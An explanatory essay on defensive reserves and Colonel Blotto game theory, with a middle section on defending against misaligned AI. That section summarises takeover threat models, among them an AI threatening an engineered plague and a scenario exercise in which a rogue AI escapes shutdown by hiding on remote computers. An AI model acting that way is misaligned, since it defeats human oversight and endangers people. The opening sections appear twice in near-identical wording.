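# Mobile Reserves and Fast Reallocation Against an Attacker Who Concentrates

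## Why does concentration favour an attacker, and what would a reserve change?

A reserve is the part of a defender's resources that is not assigned to any front, so it can be sent wherever an attack appears. A front is any separate place or system that one side can attack and the other must defend, such as a stretch of border, a power station, or a hospital's patient records. Armies and electricity grid operators keep reserves because they cannot predict where trouble will start, and fully covering every place would cost too much.

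An attacker who picks the target can concentrate, putting most of its resources on one front or a few, while a defender who must prepare in advance has to be strong everywhere. Security scholars discuss this as part of the offence-defence balance, a term that, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), comes from strategic and military studies and compares how much each side must invest to win. Many things can tilt that balance, including terrain, technology and secrecy. A reserve changes another of them, the order in which the two sides move.

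### The Colonel Blotto game

A standard model of this kind of contest in game theory is the Colonel Blotto game. Two sides with fixed budgets divide their resources over several fronts without seeing each other's choice, and the larger force wins each front. Émile Borel published the first version in 1921 and solved it for equal sides and three equal fronts. Gross and Wagner, in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, solved the game for unequal sides on two fronts and introduced the name Colonel Blotto. In 2006, Brian Roberson solved it for unequal sides on three or more equal fronts.

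Part of the difficulty is that an opponent who can anticipate a fixed plan can exploit it, so both sides generally have to randomise over a continuous range of ways to divide their resources, as Paarporn and Marden (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*.

In the classic game, each side's score is the number of fronts it wins, and two equal sides can each expect to win half. This section uses a stricter rule, which Paarporn and Marden call the weakest-link version: the defender must hold every front, so one who keeps nine out of ten has lost. This rule suits a computer network in which one break-in opens up the rest, but it is a poor fit for a country that can lose a province and fight on. There are also milder rules, such as one for a supply network whose defender needs only one unbroken route from source to destination. The penalties in the example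 below assume the strict rule, and they are smaller when the defender can survive some losses.

### Ten fronts and three orders of play

Take ten fronts and an attacker with 100 units, and let the defender win ties.

Suppose the defender commits its forces in advance, in full view of the attacker, and cannot move them in time afterwards. It then needs 100 units on each front, or 1,000 in all. With anything less, at least one front has under 100, and the attacker sends everything there. A defender with 990 units, nearly ten times the attacker's strength, is still certain to lose. Even if the defender has 1,000 units, 900 of them see no fighting when the attacker concentrates on one front.

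Now suppose both sides move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. The attacker can pick one of the ten fronts at random and send all 100 units there. The defender survives only if it has at least 100 units on that front. Each hundred units can protect at most one front in ten, so a defender with 500 units has at best an even chance of surviving.

A defender with only 100 units has far worse than one-in-ten odds of holding every front, because the attacker can also split its force. If the attacker uses all 100 of its units, the defender holds every front only by dividing its own in exactly the same way, and there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 whole units over ten fronts.

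Exact odds are easier to get if each side's budget has to hold only on average, so that a side may field more on one occasion and less on another. Paarporn and Marden give the result for this relaxed game. Write X for the defender's resources, Y for the attacker's and n for the number of fronts. The defender's chance of holding everything is then

- X / (2nY), if X is less than nY;
- 1 − nY / (2X), if X is nY or more.

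With ten fronts and an attacker with 100 units, the defender's chance of success is 5% if it has 100 units and 50% if it has 1,000. The attacker does best by putting everything on one front chosen at random, and the defender does best by drawing an amount at random and placing that amount on each of the ten. In effect, the defender fares as it would in a single contest if the attacker had ten times its actual budget.

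The 50% is lower than the certainty that 1,000 units gave earlier because the budget rule is different. Here the attacker has to keep to its budget only on average, so it can sometimes send more than 100 units, and 100 defenders on each front will not stop that attack. With strict budgets, 1,000 units hold all ten fronts every time, whether or not the attacker can see them.

Finally, if the defender can move instantly after the attacker has committed its force, 100 units are enough. If the attacker puts everything on the fourth front, the defender does the same. If the attacker sends 63 units to one front and 37 to another, the defender matches both and wins both ties. No other split works better for the attacker, but with 99 units the defender would be outnumbered on at least one front.

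The same defence therefore requires 1,000 units if the attacker moves last and 100 if the defender does. The ratio between these equals the number of fronts, so with fifty fronts it would be fifty. I take the main lesson of the example to be that concentration helps the attacker only because the defender has to decide first. Once the defender can see the concentration and match it, the attacker gains nothing from it.

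## Why does concentration favour an attacker, and what would a reserve change?

A reserve is the part of a defender's resources held back from all fronts so that it can be sent wherever an attack appears. A front here is any separate place or system that one side can attack and the other must defend, such as a stretch of border, a power station or a hospital's patient records. Armies and electricity grid operators keep reserves because they can't predict where trouble will start, and fully covering every place costs too much.

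An attacker who picks the target can concentrate, putting most of its resources on one front or a few, while a defender who must prepare in advance has to be strong everywhere. Security scholars discuss this problem in terms of the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces that phrase to strategic and military studies and describes it as a comparison of how much each side must invest to win. Terrain, technology and secrecy can all tilt the balance. So can the order in which the two sides move, which is the factor a reserve changes.

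### The Colonel Blotto game

The standard game-theoretic model of this kind of contest is the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides with fixed budgets divide their resources over several fronts at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Whoever commits more to a front wins it. Émile Borel published the first version in 1921 and solved it for two equal sides and three equal fronts. Gross and Wagner, in a 1950 memorandum for the US Air Force, solved the game for unequal sides on two fronts and introduced the name Colonel Blotto. The economist Brian Roberson solved it for unequal sides on three or more equal fronts in 2006.

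Part of the difficulty is that an opponent who can anticipate a fixed plan can exploit it, so both sides generally have to randomise over a continuous range of possible ways to divide their resources, as Paarporn and Marden (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The classic game counts fronts won, and on that count two equal sides can each expect half. Here the defender must hold every front, a stricter rule that Paarporn and Marden call the weakest-link version, so a defender who keeps nine fronts out of ten has lost. This rule suits a computer network in which one break-in opens up the rest, but it fits poorly for a country that can lose a province and fight on. Some rules are milder, such as one for a supply network whose defender needs only one unbroken route from source to destination. The penalties in the example below apply under the strict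 rule, and they shrink wherever a defender can lose some fronts without being defeated.

### Ten fronts and three orders of play

Take ten fronts and an attacker with 100 units, and let the defender win ties.

Suppose the defender commits its forces in advance, in full view of the attacker, and cannot move them afterwards in time. It then needs 100 units on each front, or 1,000 in all. With fewer, at least one front has under 100, and the attacker sends everything there. A defender with 990 units, nearly ten times the attacker's strength, still loses for certain. Even with 1,000 units, if the attacker concentrates on one front, the 900 on the other fronts do no fighting.

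If both sides instead move at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, the attacker can pick one of the ten fronts at random and send all 100 units there. The defender survives only if it has 100 units on that front. Each 100 units therefore adds at most a one-in-ten chance of survival, and a defender with 500 units has at best an even chance.

A defender with only 100 units has far worse than one-in-ten odds of holding every front, because the attacker can also split its force. If the attacker uses all 100 of its units, the defender holds every front only by choosing exactly the same division, and there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 whole units over ten fronts.

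Exact odds are easier to get if each side's budget has to hold only on average, so that a side may field more on one occasion and less on another. Paarporn and Marden give the result for this relaxed game. Write X for the defender's resources, Y for the attacker's and n for the number of fronts. The defender's chance of holding everything is then

- X / (2nY), if X is less than nY;
- 1 − nY / (2X), if X is nY or more.

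For ten fronts and an attacker with 100 units, that comes to 5% for a defender with 100 units and 50% for a defender with 1,000. The attacker's best play is to put everything on one randomly chosen front. The defender's best play is to draw an amount at random and place that same amount on all ten fronts. The defender does as well as it would in the ordinary game against an attacker with ten times the budget.

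With strict budgets, 1,000 units split evenly hold all ten fronts every time, whether or not the attacker can see them. The 50% figure is lower because it assumes the attacker's budget limit applies only on average. The attacker can then sometimes send more than 100 units, and the 100 on each front will not stop it.

Finally, if the defender can move instantly after the attacker has committed its force, 100 units are enough. If the attacker puts everything on the fourth front, the defender does the same. If the attacker sends 63 units to one front and 37 to another, the defender matches both and wins both ties. The attacker can't win a front however it divides its force. With 99 units, the defender would be outnumbered on at least one front.

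The defender therefore needs 1,000 units if the attacker moves last, but only 100 if the defender does. The first figure is ten times the second because there are ten fronts. Concentration helps the attacker only because the defender has to allocate forces first, so the advantage disappears once the defender can see the concentration and match it.

### Response time and completion time

The example gives the defender a perfect reserve. The defender sees the whole attack, decides at once and moves any distance instantly, and the attacker cannot change its plan once the defender has responded. Real defenders can only approximate this. One old method is to hold interior lines, a central position from which a force can move between fronts faster than its enemies can. But movement still takes time, and so do the steps before it, such as seeing the attack and deciding how to respond.

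A reserve helps only if its response time is shorter than the attack's completion time, both measured from the first visible sign of the attack. Response time covers detection, decision, movement and the reserve's action itself. Completion time is how long it takes before nobody can prevent or undo the damage.

Suppose an intruder needs six hours from the first alert to destroy a company's data and its backups. A security team that takes two hours to recognise the intrusion, one to decide, two to bring in specialists and half an hour to cut the connection stops the intruder with thirty minutes left. If the decision is delayed by more than those thirty minutes because a manager is asleep, the company loses the data and backups, however large the team is. A reserve that arrives in time can still fail if it is too small.

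A reserve that arrives too late can also leave the defender worse off than spreading the units evenly would. With 100 units spread evenly over ten fronts, the attacker must bring more than ten to win any one of them. If the defender instead holds all 100 back and reacts too late, a single attacking unit is enough to take a front.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) uses a similar ratio to model attackers who must get past a number of defences before anyone detects them. Its "defensive speed advantage" compares the speed of detection with the speed at which attackers overcome defences, and a value below one means that the defender is at a disadvantage. In this model, a defender who loses some of the advantage has to add defences in proportion, and small changes in the advantage have as much effect as exponential changes in the number of attacks. The ratio covers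 only detection, so a defender who detects attacks quickly but responds slowly would score well on it and still lose.

The paper also mentions that defenders can lengthen the other clock, completion time, by requiring human approval for risky actions, throttling data transfers or locking accounts. Attackers often choose to go slowly to avoid triggering alerts, but this may not help the defender, because neither clock starts until something becomes visible. An attacker who does most of the work unseen may have a completion time of only minutes, even if the whole operation took months.

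### Why the question arises for AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, and aligned otherwise. If both kinds exist, one might hope that the side with more resources wins. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) asks whether humans who control 99% of the world's resources, with misaligned AI controlling the other 1%, can expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

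Jessica Taylor argues from symmetry that they can. If the humans split into 99 groups, each a match for the AI, none of those groups should expect to gain less influence than the AI does. Her argument relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one. Christiano thinks this is not really true but close enough to serve as a working approximation, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

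The symmetry is plausible for a race to acquire resources, where an aligned AI can copy the other's methods and keep the gains for its own side, but defence is less symmetrical. One of Christiano's failure cases is an AI that threatens to release an engineered plague. Humans cannot make the same threat in return, because the AI has no body that can fall ill. Being the AI's equal also does not protect any of the 99 groups if one plague can reach them all.

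In the ten-front example, if resources translate directly into strength, a defending side that commits its resources in advance, where the attacker can see them, needs ten times the attacker's resources, or 91% of the total. A 99% share would cover at most 99 fronts. With a perfect reserve, half of the total is enough for any number of fronts. A defending side with, say, 70% of the total could therefore have no chance or hold comfortably, depending on how fast it can react.

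The resource people usually have in mind here is computing power, and its present distribution does not map onto the two sides. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than a quarter of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI, so a chip's owner and the developer whose AI runs on it are often different companies. We can't tell from these figures which systems are aligned, or how much of the hardware could be used for defence.

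Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, argue that the strict rule, under which losing one front loses everything, may be the right one for AI. Their "single domain theorem" holds that the whole defence fails if an attacking AI can win in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, since a domain counts as sufficient only if losing it loses everything. The main uncertainty is how many such domains there are. Barten and Martin suggest that making an extremely deadly bioweapon plausibly qualifies, but admit that it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any one domain. They conclude that the balance between offence and defence remains uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise treats how to steer that balance towards safety as an open question.

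In this setting, attacks may be fast and defenders slow to respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns of "flash attacks", in which an AI does in minutes what used to take weeks and compromises systems before human defenders can respond. Barten and Martin point out that an aligned AI has to obey the law. If it worked as a kind of police force, it could act only after the other AI had broken a law, and only on its own state's territory. In their worked example, monitoring systems notice a misaligned logistics AI, and human operators isolate its servers before it can consolidate its access. That outcome depends on the operators acting in time, which Barten and Martin assume without arguing for it.

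Christiano remarks near the end of his post that "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad", without copying anything. This is the case for a reserve, and it too assumes that the majority gets there in time. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter *The Real AI*, describes a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., in which the majority was too late. The players spotted the rogue AI and unplugged servers internationally, but still lost. They took a few months to lock things down properly, and by then the AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have fought it.

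A role-play can only show what its players found plausible, but detection was not what failed in this one. The author suspects that defenders might have to delegate the whole effort to AIs that act at superhuman speed, and worries about what that would involve. Delegating would speed up decisions, but it would also give those AIs control of the reserve, so they would need to be aligned themselves.

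## How much more is a unit worth if it is held back?

The ten-front example compared defenders who commit everything in advance with defenders who commit nothing. Most real defenders do some of both. A company, for example, hardens its servers and also pays a team to stand by. Such a defender needs to know how many units fixed to a front are worth one unit held back. Game theorists have worked out this exchange rate exactly for one model. It is at least two and can be much higher for a weak defender, although "held back" has a weaker meaning in that model than in military use.

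### A defender who must place everything first

The political scientist Robert Powell (2009), in *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender with no reserve, who must spread limited resources over several sites before an attacker, such as a terrorist group, chooses where to strike. Unlike in many Blotto games, the defender always has a single best allocation and doesn't randomise. The attacker also has a single best reply, except in special cases.

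The game is this simple because the attacker sees the allocation before choosing a target. Randomising helps a player only by keeping the opponent uncertain, so it doesn't help the defender here. The defender can only choose the allocation that makes the attacker's best available target as poor as possible.

Suppose three sites are worth 60, 30 and 10 to the attacker, and each unit of defence on a site lowers the chance of a successful strike there by one percentage point, starting from 100%. The defender has 80 units. Spreading them evenly leaves the attacker an expected gain of 44 at the most valuable site. Putting 60 units on that site and 20 on the site worth 30 lowers the expected gain to 24 at both. The third site needs no defence, because attacking it would gain only 10. No other allocation gives the attacker a lower maximum expected gain.

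The attacker is now indifferent between two sites. In Powell's equilibrium it strikes the one where an attack does the defender less harm, even though attacker and defender may value the sites quite differently. The defender can bring this about by moving a very small amount of defence to the site it most wants to keep, which is enough to make the attacker prefer the other one.

In Powell's earlier *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the defender can also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. This spending avoids the choice between sites, so it competes with a reserve for the same budget. Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007) concerns a defender who alone knows which sites are weak. Extra guards make a weak site safer, but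 they may also show the attacker that it is weak. In *A sequentially variant Blotto game with one-sided and incomplete information*, the defender does not know how much the attacker values each site, and the game still has essentially one equilibrium.

### Advance units and late units

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, let the defender do both. A General Lotto game is a Blotto game with the relaxed budgets described earlier, which have to hold only on average. The defender has P units to place in advance and R_A units for later, while the attacker has R_B units, all for later. Play then has two stages:

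1. The defender spreads its P units over the fronts. The attacker sees exactly where they are, and the defender can't move them again.
2. Both sides place their remaining units at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. Either side may randomise.

The defender keeps a front if it has at least as many units there as the attacker, counting both advance and late units. Its score is the share of the total value it keeps, so if it loses one front, it loses only that front's value, whereas in the ten-front example it lost everything.

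Paarporn and colleagues call advance units "pre-allocated" and late units "real-time". Their example of an advance unit is anti-virus software on a server, since attackers generally know what it can do. Their example of a late unit is an intrusion-detection system that the defender keeps moving around.

Whatever the budgets, the defender can do no better than to spread its advance units in proportion to the value of each front. If both sides then play as well as they can, the defender keeps the following share:

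- With no late units, 1 − R_B/P, or nothing if P is no larger than R_B.
- With P smaller than R_B and only a few late units (R_A above zero but below 2(R_B − P)² / (P + 2(R_B − P))), R_A / (2(R_B − P)).
- In all other cases, 1 − (R_B / 2R_A) × [(R_A + S) / (P + R_A + S)]², where S is the square root of R_A(R_A + 2P).

The formula for a few late units gives what the defender would get with no advance units against an attacker with P fewer units, so each advance unit does no more than cancel one attacking unit.

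### Where the factor of two comes from

The exchange rate is easiest to see with one kind of unit at a time, by working out what each front costs the attacker.

Suppose the defender has only advance units, P of them, spread across the fronts in proportion to value. To take a front with a tenth of the total value, the attacker must bring a tenth of P units. Each attacking unit therefore captures 1/P of the total value, wherever the attacker sends it. With R_B units the attacker takes R_B/P of the value, and the defender keeps the rest. An attacker with more than P units can outnumber the defender on every front at once and take everything.

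Now suppose the defender has only late units, and at least as many as the attacker. Its best plan is to draw a random amount for each front, with every amount from zero to twice that front's average equally likely. An attacker who sends the average wins only half the time, but would always win against a visible force of that size. To be sure of winning the front, it must send twice the average. So each attacking unit wins only 1/(2R_A) of the total value on average, and the defender keeps a fraction 1 − R_B/(2R_A).

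P advance units do as well as R_A late units when 1 − R_B/P = 1 − R_B/(2R_A). This gives P = 2R_A, so one late unit is worth two advance units.

If the defender has fewer late units than the attacker, it keeps R_A/(2R_B). Setting that equal to 1 − R_B/P gives P = 2R_B² / (2R_B − R_A). Dividing by R_A gives what Paarporn and colleagues call the effectiveness ratio, the number of advance units that replace one late unit:

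- 2, if R_A is at least R_B;
- 2R_B² / (R_A(2R_B − R_A)), if R_A is less than R_B.

With the attacker's budget fixed at 1, the numbers come out as follows.

| Late units | Share of value kept | Advance units needed to keep the same share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 1.05 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 87.5% | 8 | 2 |

The ratio has no upper limit as the defender gets weaker, mostly because a small visible force can do little alone. Against an attacker with one unit, the defender's first unit of advance force is worthless by itself, because the attacker can beat it everywhere. A defender with 0.1 late units keeps only 5% of the value, but matching that takes slightly more than one advance unit, so the ratio is 10.5.

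### The best mix depends on price

Even with a ratio of two, a defender may want some advance units, since they may be cheaper. A lock, for example, costs less than a guard who can go to any door. Paarporn and colleagues therefore give the defender a budget M, with late units priced at 1 and advance units at c. The defender should buy advance units only if c is below both 1 and M/R_B, and should then spend a fraction 2(1 − c)/(2 − c) of its budget on them.

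If a defender has a budget of 1, the attacker has one unit, and advance units are half price, the defender can spend everything on either one late unit or two advance units. It keeps half the value either way, as the ratio of two implies. It does best by spending two-thirds of its budget on advance units and a third on late ones, which buys 1.33 and 0.33 units respectively. In the share formula, S is then 1 and the square bracket is one half, so the defender keeps 1 − 1.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%, of the value.

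A mix of advance and late units beats using only one kind, even when all-advance and all-late forces do equally well. Advance units increase the force needed to take each front, and late units keep the attacker from knowing how much is needed. If the defender already has enough late units, adding a few advance units is worth nearly as much as adding the same number of late ones. For example, against an attacker with one unit, a defender with one late unit keeps 50%, and adding 0.1 of either kind raises that to about 54.5%. The two-for-one rate applies to replacing the whole late force, so it is a poor guide to which kind of unit to add next.

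Even a small discount therefore makes some advance units worth buying, at least for a defender whose budget matches the attacker's. At a price of 0.9, the defender should spend 18% of the budget on advance units, but this raises the share of the value kept only from 50% to 50.5%. At a price of 0.25, the defender should spend 86% on them and keeps 78% of the value. As long as advance units cost anything, the best plan includes some late ones.

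A poorer defender, with a budget of 0.5 against an attacker with one unit, should buy no advance units at any price above 0.5, but should spend two-thirds of its money on them at a price just below that. The jump occurs because each advance unit in this range cancels one of the attacker's. At a price of 0.4, a tenth of a unit cancels 10% of the attacker's force and costs the defender 8% of its money, so the purchase is worthwhile, and it remains so as the defender buys more. At 0.6, the same tenth costs 12%, so even the first purchase is a mistake. At a price of 0.4, the best mix of advance and late units keeps 36% of the value, compared with 25% for late units alone.

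These results assume that the attacker can't build anything in advance. Paarporn and colleagues drop that assumption for a single front, where the attacker sees the defender's advance units and can then buy its own. In their example, an advance unit costs the defender 0.2 and the attacker 0.5, and the defender's budget of 0.5 buys at most 2.5 units. By their formulas, the defender's share drops from about half to 15% as soon as the attacker can afford more than 2.5 units. From that point the defender should build nothing in advance, since the attacker can see whatever it builds and build more. They have no solution for several fronts, but the single-front case is a reason to be wary of cheap, visible defences against an attacker with plenty of money and time to prepare.

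### Unseen is different from responsive

Despite their name, the "real-time" units in this game don't respond to the attack. The defender places them at the same moment as the attacker places its own, without knowing where the attack will fall. *Strategic investments in multi-stage General Lotto games* (Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, explains that advance units are worth less because the defender doesn't randomise them and the opponent knows where they are.

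So the factor of two comes from the units being unseen and unpredictable, not from their speed. A defender could gain the same advantage by placing units months ahead, if it chose the places at random and kept them secret. A mobile force would lose the advantage if the attacker could predict where it would be.

A reserve that moves after seeing the attack is worth far more. In the ten-front example under the strict rule, suppose the attacker has 100 units on average. A defender with 2,000 visible units can put 200 on each front. The attacker can send slightly more than 200 to one front almost half the time, so the defender has about an even chance of holding every front. The earlier figures were 1,000 units for the same chance when the attacker can't see them, and 100 for a perfect reserve. A perfect reserve of 100 is still enough here if the defender's budget, like the attacker's, only has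 to hold on average.

Secrecy therefore halves the force a defender needs, however many fronts there are, while the reduction from moving second grows with the number of fronts. The General Lotto result is good evidence for hiding part of a defence, but it isn't enough to determine how much a fast reserve is worth.

Real attackers also usually see part of the defence but not all of it. In the game analysed in *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025), the defender first commits to the odds of protecting each asset, and the attacker sees those odds before choosing a target. A random patrol works like this if burglars know how often it visits each street but not which street it will visit tonight. Iqbal and colleagues caution that noisy observation or partial commitment can erase the difference between moving first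 and moving at the same time. If the attacker's scouting is poor enough, units placed in advance are worth as much as units placed late.

### When it pays to be seen

In some contests, a side does better by committing first, in full view, than by moving at the same time as its opponent. Economists call contests with a leader and a follower Stackelberg games, after Heinrich Stackelberg, who introduced the model in 1934. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of Blotto in which each side gets a share of a front's value in proportion to what it spends there. A side that spends 30 against 70 gets 30% of the value, whereas in ordinary Blotto it would get nothing.

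This change removes the main disadvantage of being seen. In the lottery version neither side needs to randomise, so neither needs to hide its allocation. The leader can always commit to the allocation it would have chosen in simultaneous play, and the follower will reply as it would have done anyway. The leader therefore can't lose by going first, and it may do better with a different allocation.

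Whether going first helps depends on how each side values the fronts. If both value them in the same proportions, going first gains nothing. Liu and colleagues prove that the only other case without a gain is when the fronts fall into two groups and the budgets are in one particular ratio.

Their worked example has two fronts. The leader values them at 1 and 5, and the follower at 1 and 0.5, so the leader mostly wants the second front and the follower prefers the first. The leader has a budget of 0.5 and the follower has 1. In simultaneous play, the leader spends 0.475 on the second front, the follower spends 0.660 there, and the leader's payoff is 2.161. If the leader commits first, it raises its spending on the first front from 0.025 to 0.136. The follower sees this and has to spend more on the front it prefers, so it cuts its spending on the second from 0.660 to 0.441. The leader's payoff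 rises to 2.458, a gain of about 14%, and the follower's falls from 1.223 to 1.079.

A leader with twice the follower's budget instead visibly puts less on the first front and more on the second. Both sides end up slightly better off, with the leader's payoff rising from 4.889 to 4.915 and the follower's from 0.611 to 0.657.

A rich leader gains little from going first because simultaneous play already gives it most of what it wants. Liu and colleagues show that going first can multiply the leader's payoff by at most the sum of the two budgets divided by the leader's own. The payoff can therefore at most double when the budgets are equal, and reach at most one and a half times its original value when the leader has twice the follower's budget. For a very poor leader the cap is so high that it hardly matters, and they report extreme cases in which the relative gain grows without limit.

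For a defender, this means using visible strength as a lure. Powell's defender similarly steers an indifferent attacker towards the site whose loss would hurt the defender least. Both methods require a defender who knows what the attacker wants and who wants something different. The lottery rule also has to fit the contest. Liu and colleagues have in mind markets such as advertising auctions and cloud services, where a smaller budget still buys a smaller share. An intruder who gets partway through a firewall has usually gained nothing, so the defender in such a contest has more reason to hide its placements.

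## How fast must a defender be able to move between fronts?

The perfect reserve in the ten-front example could reach any front instantly. Real units take time to travel, and the attacker can move while they do. The dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto game adds this travel time to the Blotto model. *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game as a problem about teams of robots, and *Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023) showed how to solve it on any map for a fixed number of turns. In this game, how large a force the defender needs depends mainly on how many fronts the attacker can reach before the defender next responds. The speed of the defender's units also matters, but only up to a point.

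### The rules

The game takes place on a graph, which is a set of points with routes between some of them. Some points are fronts that the defender must hold, and others are only places to pass through. Routes can be one-way. A unit can stay where it is only if the graph has a route from that point back to itself.

The attacker places its units first, and the defender sees them and places its own wherever it likes. Each turn after that has the same order:

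1. The defender moves, knowing where the attacker's units are now.
2. The attacker sees the defender's new position and moves.
3. If the attacker has more units than the defender at any front, the defender has lost the whole game.

Every unit can travel along one route per turn. Ties go to the defender, and there are no casualties. As in the ten-front example, a defender who loses one front loses everything, but now the defender has to hold every front on every turn.

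Moving first is a serious handicap for the defender. Shishika and colleagues chose this order as the worst case, since in practice both sides would often move at the same time.

### Looking one turn ahead

Before each move, the defender must work out how many attacking units could reach each front. Guan and colleagues work through a map with three points, all of them fronts. A unit can stay where it is, move from the second front to the third, or move from the third to either of the others. The attacker has one unit on the second front and one on the third, written [0,1,1].

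Only the attacking unit on the third front can reach the first, so the defender needs one unit on the first front. Both attacking units can reach the second and third fronts, so each of those needs two. The defender must therefore hold at least [1,2,2], or five units, although one of the paper's figure captions gives the total as 4. A formula from Shishika and colleagues also gives five. It counts each attacking unit once for every front it could occupy next, which is three for the unit on the third front and two for the other.

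Guan and colleagues call the allocations that meet all these minimums the required set. A defender survives the coming turn if its allocation is in this set, and otherwise loses to a competent attacker.

In one example, the defender has six units, two on each front, and could have survived the turn by doing nothing. Instead it moves one unit from the third front to the first, leaving only one on the third. The attacker then moves its unit from the second front to the third and wins there two to one.

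A defender who far outnumbers the attacker can also lose because its units start in the wrong places. Shishika and colleagues give an example with seven fronts, seven defending units and one attacking unit. The defender would be safe forever with one unit on each front. But four of its units start on the same front, and the attacker starts two moves from a pair of fronts that the defender can't both cover in time, so the defender loses on the second turn.

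### Planning backwards

A defender can cover every front threatened this turn and still be badly placed for the next. In another example from Shishika and colleagues, three defending units face one attacking unit on a map with five fronts. The attacker starts where it threatens three fronts, including the fifth, so the defender must put one unit on each. The attacker then moves to the second front, from which it threatens the second, third and fourth. The unit on the fifth front can't reach any of these in one move, so only two units are available to cover three fronts, and one front falls.

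To avoid such traps, Guan and colleagues compute what they call k-step safe sets. These contain every defending allocation from which the defender can survive the coming attack and k more after it. The calculation starts with the last turn:

- With no further turns to survive, the safe allocations are those in the required set.
- With one further turn, an allocation is safe if it is in the required set and the defender can get from it, in one move, to a safe allocation for each place the attacker might go next.
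- With two further turns, the same test applies, using the sets just found for one further turn, and so on.

The sets can only shrink as k grows. On one three-point map, an attacking unit on the first point can move only to the third. One defending unit on the third point is enough to meet the immediate threat. Two units there last longer, but lose by the fourth further turn. With three units, either all on the third point or one on each point, the defender can hold out indefinitely.

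If the sets stop shrinking, the defender has a plan that works forever. Guan and colleagues found that the sets always stopped shrinking on the connected two-way maps they tried, within as many rounds as the map has points, but they haven't proved that this must happen. The sets can keep shrinking on a map with a dead end, where a defender may have to send a unit every turn through a front it can't return to, while the attacker stands still and waits for the defender to run out of units.

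### Why splitting doesn't help the attacker

The safe sets assume that the attacker keeps its whole force together. Guan and colleagues prove that they also hold against an attacker who splits its force, because an attacker who can win at all can win without ever splitting up.

The proof assigns each attacking group its own share of the defence. Suppose 300 defending units can hold against 100 attacking units that move together. If 30 attackers split off, 90 defenders respond to them exactly as the 300 would have responded to the 100, and the other 210 respond to the remaining 70. If two attacking groups later merge, so do their defenders. The merged defence is then a weighted average of safe positions, which is also safe in this game.

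Splitting doesn't help the attacker here because the defender sees the division, whereas in the earlier game both sides moved at once and the defender had to guess it.

The theorem needs several assumptions besides full visibility:

- The defender can direct all its units from one centre.
- Strength is proportional to numbers, so that a third of the attack needs only a third of the defence.
- Losing one front is already total defeat, so the attacker gains nothing extra by taking two.
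- Units can be divided into any fraction.

The last of these is the most doubtful in practice. On a six-point map in the paper, holding out for two steps against one attacking unit takes 3.5 defending units, and three are too few. The plan requires sending half-units to different places, which is impossible if each unit is a robot, and may be impossible with a team of incident responders if half a team can't do half the job. An attacker might well gain by splitting its force against such a defender, since each small attack could tie up a whole team.

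### The critical resource ratio

The critical resource ratio is the smallest multiple of the attacker's resources with which a mobile defender can guarantee that no front falls. To calculate it, Guan and colleagues find the smallest force in the safe set for each place where the attacker could start, then take the largest of these forces. A longer game can raise the ratio but never lower it.

Two simple arguments give limits without computing any safe sets. Write Y for the attacker's total.

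The ratio must be at least the largest number of fronts the attacker can reach in one step, counting the front it is on if it may stay there. Suppose the attacker gathers all its units at the point from which it can reach that many fronts. The defender moves first, so it needs Y units on every one of them, because the attacker will go to any front that has fewer.

The upper limit comes from having the defender patrol. If the shortest loop of routes from a front back to itself has four steps, 4Y units spaced evenly around it and moving together will keep Y units on the front at all times. Doing this separately for every front takes Y times the sum of the loop lengths. If units can stay put, each loop has length one and the patrol is a garrison of Y units on each front. The upper limit is then Y times the number of fronts, which is what a defender who commits everything in advance would need.

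Extra mobility may favour either the defender or the attacker, since both can use every new route. On a one-way ring of five fronts where every unit has to keep moving, the ratio is 1, because the defender always knows where the attacker will be next. When Guan and colleagues make one route two-way, the ratio rises to 5, and the limits on that map are far apart, with a lower limit of 2 and an upper limit of 19. Making a neighbouring route two-way as well lowers the ratio to 4, while letting units wait at one particular front instead lowers it to 3.

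### The attacker's reach between responses

If the ten fronts form a ring with two-way routes and units can stay put, each attacking unit can remain where it is or move to either neighbouring front, so the defender needs at least three times the attacker's force. Three times is also enough, because the defender can keep three units with each attacking unit, one on the same front and one on each neighbouring front, and move all three in the same direction whenever the attacking unit moves. Against 100 attacking units the defender needs 300, compared with 1,000 if it commits them in advance, and it would still need only 300 on a ring of fifty fronts. If the routes all run one way around the ring, each attacking unit has only two options per turn, and Shishika and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's force is enough, provided the defender survives the first turn.

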